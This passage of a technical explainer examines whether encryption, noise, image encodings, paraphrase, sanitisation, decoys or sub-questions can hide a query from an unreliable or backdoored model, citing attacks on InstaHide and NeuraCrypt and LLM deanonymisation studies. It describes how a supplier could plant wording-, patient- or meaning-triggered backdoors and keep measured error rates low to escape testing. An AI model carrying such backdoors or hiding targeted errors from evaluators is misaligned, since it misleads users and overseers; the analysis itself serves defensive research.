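This does not fully replace separate provers. It seemed to because, as Kalai explains, the server cannot distinguish the other encrypted questions from encryptions of 0, which it could have made itself, so they should not help it cheat. Dwork, Langberg, Naor, Nissim and Reingold showed in 2004 that this reasoning has a gap. According to *Spooky Encryption and its Applications* (Dodis, Halevi and colleagues, 2016), the 2004 work proved that secure encryption prevents the answer to one question from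 depending on another question. The answers can still be correlated in ways that separate provers could not achieve.

For example, suppose a client sends each of two provers a random bit as a question, and each replies with a bit. If both questions are 1, the client accepts only if the replies differ. Otherwise, it accepts only if they match. Provers who cannot communicate pass at most three quarters of the time, even if they agree on a plan beforehand. They can reach three quarters by always replying 0, which fails only when both questions are 1. No plan can satisfy all four cases. Each prover's reply to each question appears in exactly two of them, so the replies must differ in an even number of cases, but the client requires them to differ in exactly one.

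A single procedure that sees both questions can pass every time. It chooses the first reply by tossing a fair coin, then makes the second reply agree or differ as the client requires. Each reply on its own is still a fair coin toss whatever the two questions are, so it carries no information about the other question.

Answers with this property are *no-signalling*. In Kalai's definition, the joint distribution of the answers to any subset of the questions depends only on the questions in that subset. Secure encryption forces a server to give no-signalling answers, up to a negligible difference, but does not force it to compute each answer from the corresponding question alone.

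Dodis and colleagues constructed an encryption scheme and a proof system for which, Kalai reports, a server can make the client accept a false statement. The attack uses specially designed schemes, so it does not show that every homomorphic encryption scheme is vulnerable. In one construction, all the public keys depend on common public randomness. Rothblum explains in *Spooky Encryption and its Application* that removing this condition required a stronger assumption about program obfuscation.

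One solution is to design proofs that remain reliable when the answers are correlated in this way. *How to Delegate Computations* (Kalai, Raz and Rothblum, 2013) does this for every deterministic computation. If the computation takes t steps on an input of length n, the client's work grows slightly faster than n, and the server's work is polynomial in t.

### What correlated answers do to a corrector

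A corrector is less vulnerable than these proof systems because its single-round bound depends only on how often each answer is wrong. Under secure encryption, the other queries cannot noticeably change that probability. The bound ke therefore still holds, however the answers are correlated.

The correlation between the errors in the two answers can still depend on the target. Suppose a server adds 1 to each answer with probability 10% in the corrector for 7x. For every target except 37, it adds 1 to both answers or to neither, so the error cancels in the subtraction. For 37, it never adds 1 to both, so a round fails 20% of the time. The strategy is no-signalling because each answer is wrong 10% of the time for every target. A user who tested the whole corrector on all 100 other targets would see no failures. That test therefore can't replace measuring e, which correctly limits the failure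 rate to at most 20% for every target.

Correlated errors also weaken the vote. A server that receives all 44 encrypted queries together can concentrate its errors in a few of the 11-round votes, just as a session with memory can. With e at 1%, the guaranteed upper bound on a vote's failure rate rises from 1.6 in a million to 7.3%. The server can use one random draw to choose which answers to spoil, without reading any query, so this doesn't require an unusual encryption scheme.

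### Hiding from the operator and hiding from the function

Encryption hides a query from the machine's operator, but the program's answer still depends on the query's contents. Kalai's definition of fully homomorphic encryption requires the decrypted result to be C(m), the program's ordinary output for m. If a client on Eve's favoured list encrypts his tax filing, the operator cannot read his name, but the decrypted answer is still "pass". Encrypting any input in the model's error set does not change the wrong answer the model gives.

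The same limit applies to *Slalom* (2018), a system by Tramèr and Boneh that runs a neural network partly on trusted hardware and partly on a faster, untrusted processor. Most of the network's computation is in linear layers, which multiply a list of numbers z by a matrix of weights W. The trusted part disguises z by adding a random r and sends z + r to the processor. The processor returns W(z + r), and the trusted part subtracts Wr, computed in advance, to get Wz.

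This is the same algebra as in the corrector for linear functions, but the target function is different. A corrector for 7x recovers the true value of 7x from a program that is sometimes wrong. *Slalom* recovers Wz, where W contains the network's own weights, so it also reproduces any backdoor a supplier has planted in those weights. The disguise hides z from the processor, but the trusted part removes it after each layer, so the network still computes its usual output on x.

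The table compares ways of sending a query when one operator runs the model, assuming that the operator runs it as supplied and that the model keeps no state between queries.

| What the user sends | Can the operator learn x? | Can a backdoor react to x? |
|---|---|---|
| x in plain text | Yes | Yes |
| x under homomorphic encryption | No | Yes |
| x + r and r in separate sessions | Yes, by comparing its records | No |
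| x + r and r, each encrypted under its own key | No | No |

A user worried only about a backdoor in a fixed model can therefore send hidden queries in fresh sessions without encrypting them. The operator can even keep complete records, as long as they never reach the model. If the operator might read the records and change the answers, the user also needs encryption. Even with encryption, the operator could spoil answers without knowing x, so the user would have to measure e on encrypted queries that the operator cannot tell apart from the corrector's.

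## Hiding an image from a classifier

To hide an image x from a classifier exactly, a corrector would need queries that look like random ordinary images whatever x is, and a rule that computes the label of x from the labels of those queries. It could easily meet the first requirement alone by sending random photographs, whose labels give no information about x, or the second alone by sending x itself, which hides nothing.

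Adding a random image to x, as the corrector for linear functions adds a random input, neither hides x nor recovers its label. Suppose x shows a cat and r, a randomly chosen photograph, shows a car. The corrector queries the pixel-by-pixel average of the two, and then r alone. The average looks like a double exposure, which few photo collections contain, and the cat is still faintly visible in it. If the classifier answers "car" both times, the corrector can't subtract one answer from the other to get "cat", because labels can't be added and subtracted like numbers modulo 101.

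Modular arithmetic would hide the image x but make the classifier's answer useless. If every pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255 and the corrector adds an independent, uniformly random number to each modulo 256, the query is uniform noise for every x, and noise has no correct label.

Practical methods therefore alter x at random while preserving its label, and take the classifier's answer as the label of x. The lemma on single queries implies that such a query must reveal at least the label, and most methods reveal far more.

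### Gaussian noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a version of randomized smoothing in which the user makes many copies of an image x and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The classifier labels each noisy copy, and the user returns the most common label. The more the distributions of noisy copies of two images overlap, the less the classifier can tell from a single query which image the user started with.

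The total variation distance between two such clouds, centered on images x and x′, is 2Φ(s/2σ) − 1. Here s is the distance between the images, meaning the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The event that best separates the clouds is "the query is closer to x than to x′". Only the noise along the line from x to x′ affects this event, and a noisy copy of x ends up closer to x′ only if that part of the noise exceeds s/2. The event therefore has probability Φ(s/2σ) for copies of x and 1 − Φ(s/2σ) for copies of x′, and the difference between these probabilities is the total variation distance.

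A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1 here. Two such images are 10 apart if their values typically differ by 0.18. Two 224 × 224 images with the same typical difference are 70 apart. The table gives the total variation distance between the clouds.

| Noise σ | Images 0.5 apart | Images 10 apart | Images 70 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
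| 10 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

With σ = 1, a single noisy copy is almost always enough to tell which of two images 10 apart it came from. Reducing the total variation distance between the distributions of their noisy copies to 0.08 takes σ = 50, which is far larger than the pixel values, since those lie between 0 and 1. With that much noise, even the best possible rule could tell an entirely black 32 × 32 RGB image from an entirely white one only 71% of the time.

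Classifiers stop working well long before that. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were right on 67% of images with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which adapts the method to classifiers that someone else has trained, describes the same trade-off between robustness and accuracy. It cleans up each noisy copy before passing it to the classifier. This makes the queries look more like ordinary images and reveals nothing extra about x, but it cannot restore detail that the noise has erased.

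Voting over many copies does not solve the problem. Suppose a cat and a dog are 10 apart and σ is 50. The best rule for telling them apart is right on 54% of noisy copies, so a vote over about 430 copies would be right 95% of the time. But a strategic program that changed its answer on 8% of the noisy cats would be right on only 46% of them, and a longer vote would make the wrong label more likely to win. A program that remembers its queries could also average 100 copies with σ = 50 to get the equivalent of one copy with σ = 5, for which the distance is 0.68.

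### What smoothing protects against

Smoothing hides small changes to an image. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee of this, stated here for two classes. Suppose the classifier gives label A to a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. If someone moves x by a distance s, that fraction can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). It falls that far when a flat boundary separates the two labels and x moves straight towards it. The smoothed label therefore cannot change as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 1.16 for σ = 0.5 and p = 99%.

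A change of size 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifiers correctly labeled 49% of test images with a guarantee that no change up to size 0.5 would alter the label. The figure was 37% for changes up to size 1 and 12% for changes up to size 3. Random guessing would be right on 0.1% of images.

The guaranteed label A can still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an attack in which the classifier errs throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen x, and the formula for the clouds shows how easily an opponent can carry it out. Suppose σ is 1 and the user has 10,000 test images, all at least 10 away from x. The opponent makes the classifier err whenever a query is closer to x than to any test image. The classifier then errs on at least 99.7% of the noisy copies of x, but the chance that a given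 noisy copy of a test image triggers the error is below one in 3 million. Smoothing would return the wrong label for x and guarantee that small changes to x don't alter that label.

The opponent does not have to supply the model. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work by Schneider and colleagues (2024) in which an attacker defeats smoothing by tampering with the data that an honest training procedure uses.

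### Crops, flips and shifts

A user can also shift, crop or mirror an image at random. Suppose the corrector shifts a 32 × 32 image by a random amount in each direction, wrapping pixels around the edges, and mirrors it half the time. This gives 2,048 versions. The query has the same distribution whichever version the user started with, so the position and orientation are perfectly hidden. But two images that are not versions of each other never produce the same query, so the total variation distance between their query distributions is 1.

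These transformations can disrupt a backdoor that is triggered by a white square in one exact position, because only about one version in a thousand leaves the square there. They do nothing against a backdoor that is triggered by a particular face wherever it appears. An opponent who knows about the random shifts can also train the model to detect the square in every position.

### InstaHide

InstaHide uses a much more drastic transformation. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, designed it for hospitals and others who want to train a shared classifier without revealing their images. The owner encodes each training image in two steps:

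1. Mix it with k − 1 other images, using random weights that add up to 1. In the version considered more secure, one of these images is also private and the rest come from a large public collection.
2. Flip the sign of each pixel value with probability one half. The values are centred on zero beforehand, so about half are negative.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 0.6 in the private image and −0.4, 0.1 and 0.8 in the other three, and the weights are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The mixture is 0.32, and the encoded value is either 0.32 or −0.32. The owner draws new images, weights and signs for every encoding.

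Huang and colleagues present this as a form of instance hiding. They start from the linear case with a single helper, where the user picks a random r for which she already knows f(r) and asks only for f(x + r). The sign flips imitate adding a random bit modulo 2. If pixel values could only be 1 or −1, a random flip would hide them perfectly. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the flip removes only the sign, since 0.32 and −0.32 have the same absolute value.

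The classifier learns from encoded images. The user also encodes each test image ten times and averages the predictions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, accuracy with k = 6 was 89.6%, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, with k = 4 and only private images mixed, it was 72.6%, compared with 77.4%. The ImageNet classifier's accuracy on plain test images was 1.4%, so a user would have to measure the error rate on encoded images.

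Huang and colleagues had reasons to think the encoding was secure. Finding the public images in a mixture by trying every combination would take about 10¹⁴ attempts for k = 4. They also compared 400 encodings of each of ten images and could not tell the images apart using simple statistics or a standard test for differences between distributions. They conjectured that even identifying which encodings contained the same image was hard, and published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge.

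### The attack on InstaHide

In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) solved the challenge in under an hour of computation. They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which cancels the sign flips. They then used a neural network, trained on encodings they had made themselves, to judge whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time. They compared all pairs of the 5,000 encodings and used the results to sort the encodings into 100 groups, one for each private image. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group and was right 96% of the time.

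Each private image appears in about 100 encodings. Averaging the encodings in a group gives a recognisable picture, because the other images in the mixtures partly cancel out. Carlini and colleagues did better by searching for the 100 images that best fit all the encodings at once. The published labels helped because InstaHide mixes labels with the same weights as the images. A separate attack on the software's random number generator had revealed the original images, and the reconstructions were nearly identical to them.

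Another attack needs only one encoding of each image, but the attacker must know the public images. A network restores the missing signs, and the attacker then identifies the public images in the mixture and subtracts them. The attack fails for a small share of images and recovers the rest almost perfectly.

Huang and colleagues replied that the main attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images. They also pointed out that in the usual application, participants share only the training updates they compute from encodings, so an attacker doesn't see the encodings.

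Neither reply would help a corrector. The classifier that answers a query receives the encoding as its input, and it can err on x by recognising it, without reconstructing it. Suppose a supplier builds Carlini and colleagues' second network into a classifier, together with four stored encodings of x, and makes the classifier err whenever the network reports a match. If the network's mistakes are evenly split between misses and false alarms, the classifier errs on about 96% of the encodings of x. The false alarms affect about 4% of other encodings, which might go unnoticed in a classifier that already gets 10% wrong.

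### NeuraCrypt

NeuraCrypt, which Yala and colleagues proposed in 2021 for sharing medical images, uses a neural network with random weights as its secret key, whereas InstaHide needs no lasting secret. The owner cuts each image into patches, runs every patch through the network, adds a code for the patch's position, and shuffles the patches. The network stays the same for all images, but the shuffling changes each time. A classifier then learns from the encoded patches.

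In *NeuraCrypt is not private*, Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021) attacked NeuraCrypt in a matching game that its designers had set. The attacker receives a set of chest X-rays and their encodings in random order, and has to match each X-ray to its encoding. Carlini and colleagues matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine.

They started with a network that correctly classified whether an encoded patch came from a given original patch 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining the evidence from all patches raised the accuracy for whole images above 95%. The matching was still poor, because each image has thousands of wrong partners and only one right one. But the position codes left traces that revealed how the patches had been shuffled. Undoing the shuffling improved the matching, and repeating these steps made it perfect.

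The attack also recovers a close copy of the secret network. The network has about 30 million weights, and each matched pair supplies about half a million numbers, so 60 pairs are enough to determine it. For a corrector this is worse than the matching itself, because a supplier who trains a classifier on encoded images could use the copy to encode x and plant an error in the classifier's answer on that encoding.

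Yala and colleagues objected that a real attacker would not have the originals, and that their challenge for attackers who see only encodings and similar public images remained unsolved. Carlini and colleagues answered that a patient can get some originals by having a scan. Self-correction by definition allows the opponent to know x, but that is much less than knowing 14,643 originals. The published attack therefore shows that the scheme gives no general guarantee, but it does not show that every supplier who knows x could target x.

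### Why useful encodings give images away

Both attacks exploit a general conflict. If a classifier can read useful labels from encodings, those labels help to tell the encodings apart. A theorem in Carlini and colleagues' paper on InstaHide makes this precise under three conditions:

- The encoder processes each image separately, without using its label.
- Classifiers trained on encodings can predict the original image's label from one encoding, with an error rate of ε.
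- The same encoder works for m different yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows a face or was taken outdoors. The questions must be varied enough that a random image's answers differ from any fixed list of m answers in at least a fraction γ of places, with probability 99%.

The attacker trains one classifier for each of the m questions and applies them all to an encoding to get m predicted answers. To test whether the encoding came from image x₀, the attacker computes the fraction of predictions that disagree with the true answers for x₀ and says "yes" if it is below γ.

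If the encoding did come from x₀, a fraction ε of the predictions are wrong on average, so the fraction reaches γ with probability at most ε/γ. If it came from another random image, the predictions have nothing to do with x₀, and the attacker says "yes" at most 1% of the time. The two rates of saying "yes" therefore differ by at least 0.99 − ε/γ. (Carlini and colleagues call this figure an advantage over the 50% success rate of guessing, but such an advantage cannot exceed 0.5, so the figure makes sense only as a difference between the two rates.)

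With 150 independent questions, each with "yes" as the answer for half of all images, γ can be 0.4. If the classifiers are right 90% of the time, the difference is at least 0.74, so the total variation distance between the encodings of two typical images is also at least 0.74. For any distribution D on which the user measures the error rate, the encodings of at least one of the two images are therefore at least 0.37 away from D. This means some error set is at least 37 percentage points more likely to contain a query for that image than a query drawn from D. If the classifiers are right only 60% of the time, the bound is negative and the theorem rules nothing out.

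The theorem does not cover an encoder designed for a single question. For example, such an encoder could replace each image with its label, which hides everything else and allows perfect accuracy. But the encoder must then be able to classify the images itself. Carlini and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, which assumes that both labels are equally common. For any τ, either an attacker can tell apart encodings of images with the same label, with a success rate at least 1/2 − ε − τ above chance, or someone can use the encoder to build a classifier with accuracy 1 − τ. Suppose no one can build a classifier with 95% accuracy for some task (τ = 0.05), but classifiers reach 90% on encoded images (ε = 0.1). An attacker can then guess which of two images with the same label an encoding came from, and be right at least 85% of the time.

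NeuraCrypt describes an ideal encoder that would turn each image into a random-looking image with the same label. Carlini and colleagues show that anyone with such an encoder needs only two labelled images, say one cat and one dog, to recognise all the others. The user encodes the cat and the dog many times, trains a classifier to separate the two sets of encodings, and applies it to encodings of a new image. If the new image shows a cat, its encodings have the same distribution as those of the first cat, so a vote over the classifier's outputs identifies it, and the user does not need the unreliable program.

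These theorems concern labels that a classifier can read from one encoding. They don't rule out a corrector that, like the one for multiplication, combines the answers to several queries, none of which reveals the label of x on its own. To build such a corrector for photographs, the builder would have to find a rule that relates the labels of different images.

### Randomizing the training instead of the query

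A user who trains the classifier can also defend it by limiting how much an attacker can influence it. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) develops a general version of this defence. The attacker may change a limited number of training images and their labels, each by a limited amount, and may also make a limited change to the test image, for example by adding a mark that triggers the backdoor. The user trains many classifiers on random samples of the training set, can add noise to the images and labels, and takes a vote. A certificate then guarantees that no attack within these limits could have changed the result.

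The certificate depends on how far an attack can shift the distribution of everything that enters the vote. Rose and Oprea group the random samples by how strongly the attack affects them, bound the shift within each group, and weight each bound by the group's probability. For example, suppose there are 50,000 training images, each classifier learns from 500 random draws, and the attacker has altered 20 images in any way. Then 82% of the samples contain no altered images, and only the change to the test image affects them. If that change has size 0.25 and the user adds noise with σ = 0.5, the distributions of the noisy image with and without the change are 0.20 apart in total variation distance. The other 18% of samples may shift completely, so the overall distance is at most 0.82 × 0.20 + 0.18, or about 0.34. An attack can lower the leading label's share of the vote by at most this much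 and raise another label's share by the same amount, so a lead of 85% to 15% is safe.

Rose and Oprea also use other measures of distance, which can give stronger certificates. They say their paper is the first to certify this combination of random sampling and added noise against attackers who can change an image only by a limited amount, for a wide range of ways to measure that amount.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) reaches similar certificates with tools from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much one person's data can affect a result. This lets the user analyse the randomness in training and the noise in the test image separately, then combine the two bounds. One of the paper's training methods adds noise to every model update, and another trains separate models on separate parts of the data.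 The experiments used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

This approach replaces the random-error assumption with a limit on how much of the training data and the test image an attacker can change. The limit is reasonable for a company that trains its own classifier on photographs from the internet, since a stranger may have planted 20 of them. It does not cover Eve, who controls all of the training and delivers a finished model. The certificate also compares the result only with what the same procedure would have produced from unaltered data, so it does not detect errors the classifier would have made anyway.

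## Hiding a question in natural language

Unlike photographs, questions in natural language have known relations between their right answers. A reworded question has the same answer as the original, and the answers to two easy questions can determine the answer to a harder one. A corrector could use these relations to avoid sending the target question itself.

Suppose a doctor wants to ask a medical language model: "My patient is a 34-year-old teacher in Leeds with myasthenia gravis and a urinary infection. May she take ciprofloxacin?" Myasthenia gravis is a rare disease that weakens the muscles. Ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, can make the weakness worse, and its US label includes a warning to avoid it in these patients. The correct answer, f(x), is therefore "no".

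Eve, the dishonest supplier from the tax example, wants the model to answer "yes". She could plant a *wording error*, which makes the model err whenever a question contains a phrase such as "May she take". A *patient error* would depend on details about the person, such as "teacher" and "Leeds" appearing together. A *meaning error* would affect every question about ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis, however the doctor phrases it.

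### Paraphrase

A paraphraser might send "Is ciprofloxacin safe for a Leeds schoolteacher, aged 34, who has myasthenia gravis and a bladder infection?" This question still reveals the disease, the drug and the patient to the model, so paraphrasing protects only against errors that depend on the wording.

Rewording an input can be an effective defense against backdoor triggers. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes an attack in which queries with grammatical errors made a search system return passages that the attacker had planted. When ChatGPT rewrote the queries first, it corrected the grammar, and the attack succeeded no more often than on clean queries. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) tested triggers made of rare phrases. Translating each input into French and back cut the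 attack's success rate from 100% to 42.2% on film reviews, and to 22.5% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. It also cut accuracy on ordinary inputs, from 95.3% to 85.8% on the film reviews and from 84.3% to 79.2% on the other task.

Instead of assuming that errors are random, such defences assume that paraphrasing removes the trigger but preserves the meaning of an ordinary input, as *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes. This assumption fails when the error depends on the question's meaning. If the model wrongly answers "yes" to every question that means the same as x, every faithful paraphrase of x is in the error set. A vote over a thousand paraphrases is then unanimous and wrong, as it would be over a thousand repetitions of x.

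Attackers already build triggers of this kind. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack on image generators in which the trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene. The attacker writes many prompts that express the combination in different words and uses all their encodings as the trigger.

A less faithful paraphraser might produce a query outside the error set, but the answer to that query would no longer answer x. By the lemma on single queries, any query whose answer also serves as the answer to x must reveal at least f(x).

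### Replacing the patient's details

The doctor could also change the patient's identifying details. *Prϵϵmpt* (2025) defines a *prompt sanitiser* that marks the sensitive words in a prompt, replaces them using a secret key, and sends the altered prompt to the model. It then uses the key to restore the original words in the reply. The teacher from Leeds might become a librarian from Bristol, and the sanitiser would change any mention of Bristol in the reply back to Leeds.

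This works only when replacing a detail changes nothing in the correct answer except mentions of that detail. If the sanitiser replaced ciprofloxacin with a drug that is safe for this patient, the model could correctly answer "yes", and restoring the name would turn that answer into dangerous advice. The disease and the drug therefore have to stay in the question, so meaning errors remain.

The sanitiser removes errors that target a particular patient if it replaces the patient's details with ones drawn at random from the patients who normally appear in such questions. The query then has the same distribution for the teacher from Leeds as for any other patient with this disease and this drug. Replacing the details with "[REDACTED]" is worse for correction, because ordinary questions rarely contain that marker. A strategic program could err on every question that contains it, with almost no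 effect on its measured error rate.

Some details, such as a patient's pregnancy or kidney disease, can't be replaced without changing the question. The sanitiser must also find the details it needs to replace. The one in *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) leaves a detail in the prompt when its detector's confidence is below a threshold, unless the detail belongs to a high-risk category.

Removing obvious identifiers can leave the sensitive fact visible. In *PromptPET*, Yang and Iqbal (2026) describe a user who states an age and a home town, mentions a recent diagnosis of depression, and asks for a therapist nearby. Standard software masks the age and the town but keeps the diagnosis. Even if the software also removed the word "depression", the request for a therapist would suggest it.

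### What models recover from redacted text

*PromptGraph* (2026) distinguishes two attacks on sanitised prompts. One recovers the hidden words from the context, and the other infers what kind of sensitive attribute the user has, even if the words stay hidden. A backdoor can work without either attack fully succeeding, because it only has to react to its target patient more often than to others.

*The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes a simple attack on sanitisers that replace words at random under a differential-privacy guarantee. The attacker runs the sanitiser on its own texts, shows a language model a few pairs of sanitised and original text, and asks it to restore the target text. Since Eve knows the corrector's method, she can produce as many pairs as she needs.

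Redacted interviews can still contain enough information to identify the speaker. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), a language model helped to identify the publications behind 6 of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues identified both participants from the same collection of interviews and users of the forum Hacker News with high precision.

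The true identities in that collection are not public, so *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) uses 822 artificial interviews generated from public facts about real people. It tests defences on 143 interviews whose subjects at least one of 12 model configurations had already identified. On average, the configurations named the right person in 75.1% of the unmodified interviews. Masking names of people, places and organisations lowered this to 62.0%, and paraphrasing the masked text lowered it to 45.9%. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2%, the best result from changing the text, but several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Instructing the models not to identify anyone lowered the rate further, to 21.6%, but a backdoored model could ignore that instruction.

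Most of those configurations could search the web, which a backdoored model may be unable to do. Without search, three of the models still identified 15% to 28% of all 822 people. These people had published details about themselves, so the rates would be lower for an ordinary patient.

The doctor's writing style is another clue. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of machine-learning papers. It named the user behind 31% of Reddit comments, but only 2% when the user had not been active in the same subforum in the past year.

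Much of the evidence of who wrote a text is in its content, which a paraphrase keeps. In a test on 34 recent papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named at least one author for 12% of the papers when given five topic keywords, 53% when given the title and abstract, and 76% when given the full text. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting text with AI gives only partial protection. A model is unlikely to recognise an obscure doctor from one short question, but Eve could train it on that doctor's writing.

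In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 papers on private prompts and 11 publicly available tools. They argue that sanitising lacks rigorous guarantees, and found that more than half of the papers did not discuss how their methods might fail.

### Generalising the question

The doctor might instead ask, "Can someone with a disease of the nerves or muscles take an antibiotic?" This question names only two broad categories, so errors that depend on the words "myasthenia gravis" or "ciprofloxacin" no longer apply. But the correct answer is that it depends on the disease and the antibiotic, which doesn't help the patient.

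Yang and Iqbal measured this trade-off on 2,182 real chatbot prompts. They applied one of four treatments to every sensitive detail their software found. GPT-4.1 then answered each altered prompt and used that prompt to infer an advertising profile of the user. The privacy score measures how far this profile is from the one inferred from the original prompt. The answer score measures how much of the original answer remains. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the share of prompts with a privacy score above 0.5 but an answer score below 0.5.

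| Treatment of each detail | Privacy | Answer | Private but poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.4% |
| Delete | 0.59 | 0.63 | 25.2% |
| Generalise | 0.70 | 0.65 | 25.4% |
| Replace | 0.62 | 0.67 | 24.2% |
| Add a decoy | 0.77 | 0.76 | 7.4% |

Deleting the details that mattered most to the answer removed about 3.7 times as much of the answer's content as deleting the same number of unimportant details. In the medical question, the disease and the drug matter most.

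Designers of sanitisers therefore leave such details alone. The strictest instructions in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) tell the sanitiser to remove everything possible except information that is "the question itself". *Need to Know* (2026) scores privacy only by the details the task does not need, and separately rewards a rewrite for keeping the details the task does need. The method in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) first identifies an interview's main topic in order to preserve it. These choices are sensible for privacy, but a meaning error depends on exactly the information they keep.

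A better general question asks for a list: "Which antibiotics should people with diseases of the nerves or muscles avoid?" The doctor then looks for ciprofloxacin in the reply. The question is the same for every antibiotic and every such disease, so it hides the target perfectly within that group. But because it is a fixed question that few people ask, Eve can make the model leave ciprofloxacin off the list while barely changing its measured error rate. Repeating the question returns the same incomplete list.

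### Sub-questions

A corrector could split the question into "How does ciprofloxacin affect the signals between nerves and muscles?" and "Which effects of a drug are dangerous in myasthenia gravis?" If each is asked in a fresh session, neither session mentions both the drug and the disease. A model that errs only on the combination answers both questions correctly, and the doctor can infer from the answers that the drug is unsafe.

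This defeats a meaning error that Eve planted without expecting the split. A strategic program is harder to defeat, because Eve knows the method. She can make the model deny that ciprofloxacin affects those signals, which few users ask about. The four-product split for multiplication avoids this problem because each part of a factor is random, so Eve can't learn the factor from any one part. But the parts of a medical question each carry some of its meaning, and they are the same every time.

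Splitting also reduces accuracy. Doctors know some drug risks only from case reports about a particular disease, and can't infer the answer from any known mechanism. Combining the replies also takes medical knowledge.

Existing systems use a small model on the user's own machine to protect the private parts of a question. In PAPILLON, the local model writes a redacted query for a stronger remote model, then adapts the reply to the original question. According to *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), PAPILLON maintained answer quality on 85.5% of queries while leaking 7.5% of the private information. In *P2Skill* (2026), the local model divides a task into subtasks, lists the private facts in each, and judges whether a small model could solve it. A question about a rare disease is difficult for such systems because the private part is also the part the user needs the stronger model to answer.

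These systems measure leakage in a way that does not suit correction. *Privacy-R1* (2025) treats a private fact as leaked if it appears in any prompt to the remote model. By that measure, the two medical sub-questions leak both the disease and the drug. This overstates the leak for a program without memory, since no session contains both. A low average leak can also understate the risk, because a strategic program may still recognise one particular question.

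### Decoys

Adding a decoy scored best in Yang and Iqbal's comparison. Their software left the request for a therapist in the prompt, added a request for a dentist, and told the chatbot to answer the two separately. It then deleted the dentist part of the reply, and recovered the answer to the real request in 97.6% of cases. The real need is still in the prompt, but the advertising profile becomes less accurate because it mixes two people's needs. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes a version that puts the decoys in separate prompts. In its example, a question about Swahili food runs in parallel with decoys about Italian and American food.

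In the medical case, the doctor could send nine other questions about drugs and diseases along with the real one, in random order. If the decoys are realistic, someone who reads all ten can only guess which one is real, and will be right 10% of the time.

But the tenth question is still x. A fixed program that errs on x gives the wrong answer whether or not it can identify which answer the doctor will use. Decoys therefore do nothing against wording, patient or meaning errors, and the failure probability for such an x stays at 100% even with ten times as many calls.

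Decoys do help against an operator who alters answers while the program is running. If the operator can spoil only one answer in ten, the answer to the real question is left intact nine times out of ten. But if the procedure is repeated for a vote and the decoys change in every round, x is the only question that recurs, and anyone with a record of two rounds can pick it out. Keeping the same nine decoys avoids this.

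The doctor can also include decoys whose answers she knows, to test the model. This would expose a model that is often wrong about drugs, but not one that is wrong about only a single combination.

### Sending internal states instead of words

A user could also run the first layers of a language model locally and send a server the resulting *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the network computes from the text. *TextHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) tried to make such numbers safe to share by adding an encryption step during shared training, much as InstaHide did for images, and reported an average accuracy loss of 1.9%. Its security analysis relied on a conjecture that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

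Unencrypted hidden states do not hide the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last *token* (word or word fragment). The theorem applies to the usual language model architecture if its components are smooth functions, its weights start at random values, and it is trained with a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

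The proof fixes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their final hidden states as a function of the network's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so it is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same final hidden state, which would be a collision. A gradient step cannot map a region with volume into a set with no volume, so training does not create collisions either.

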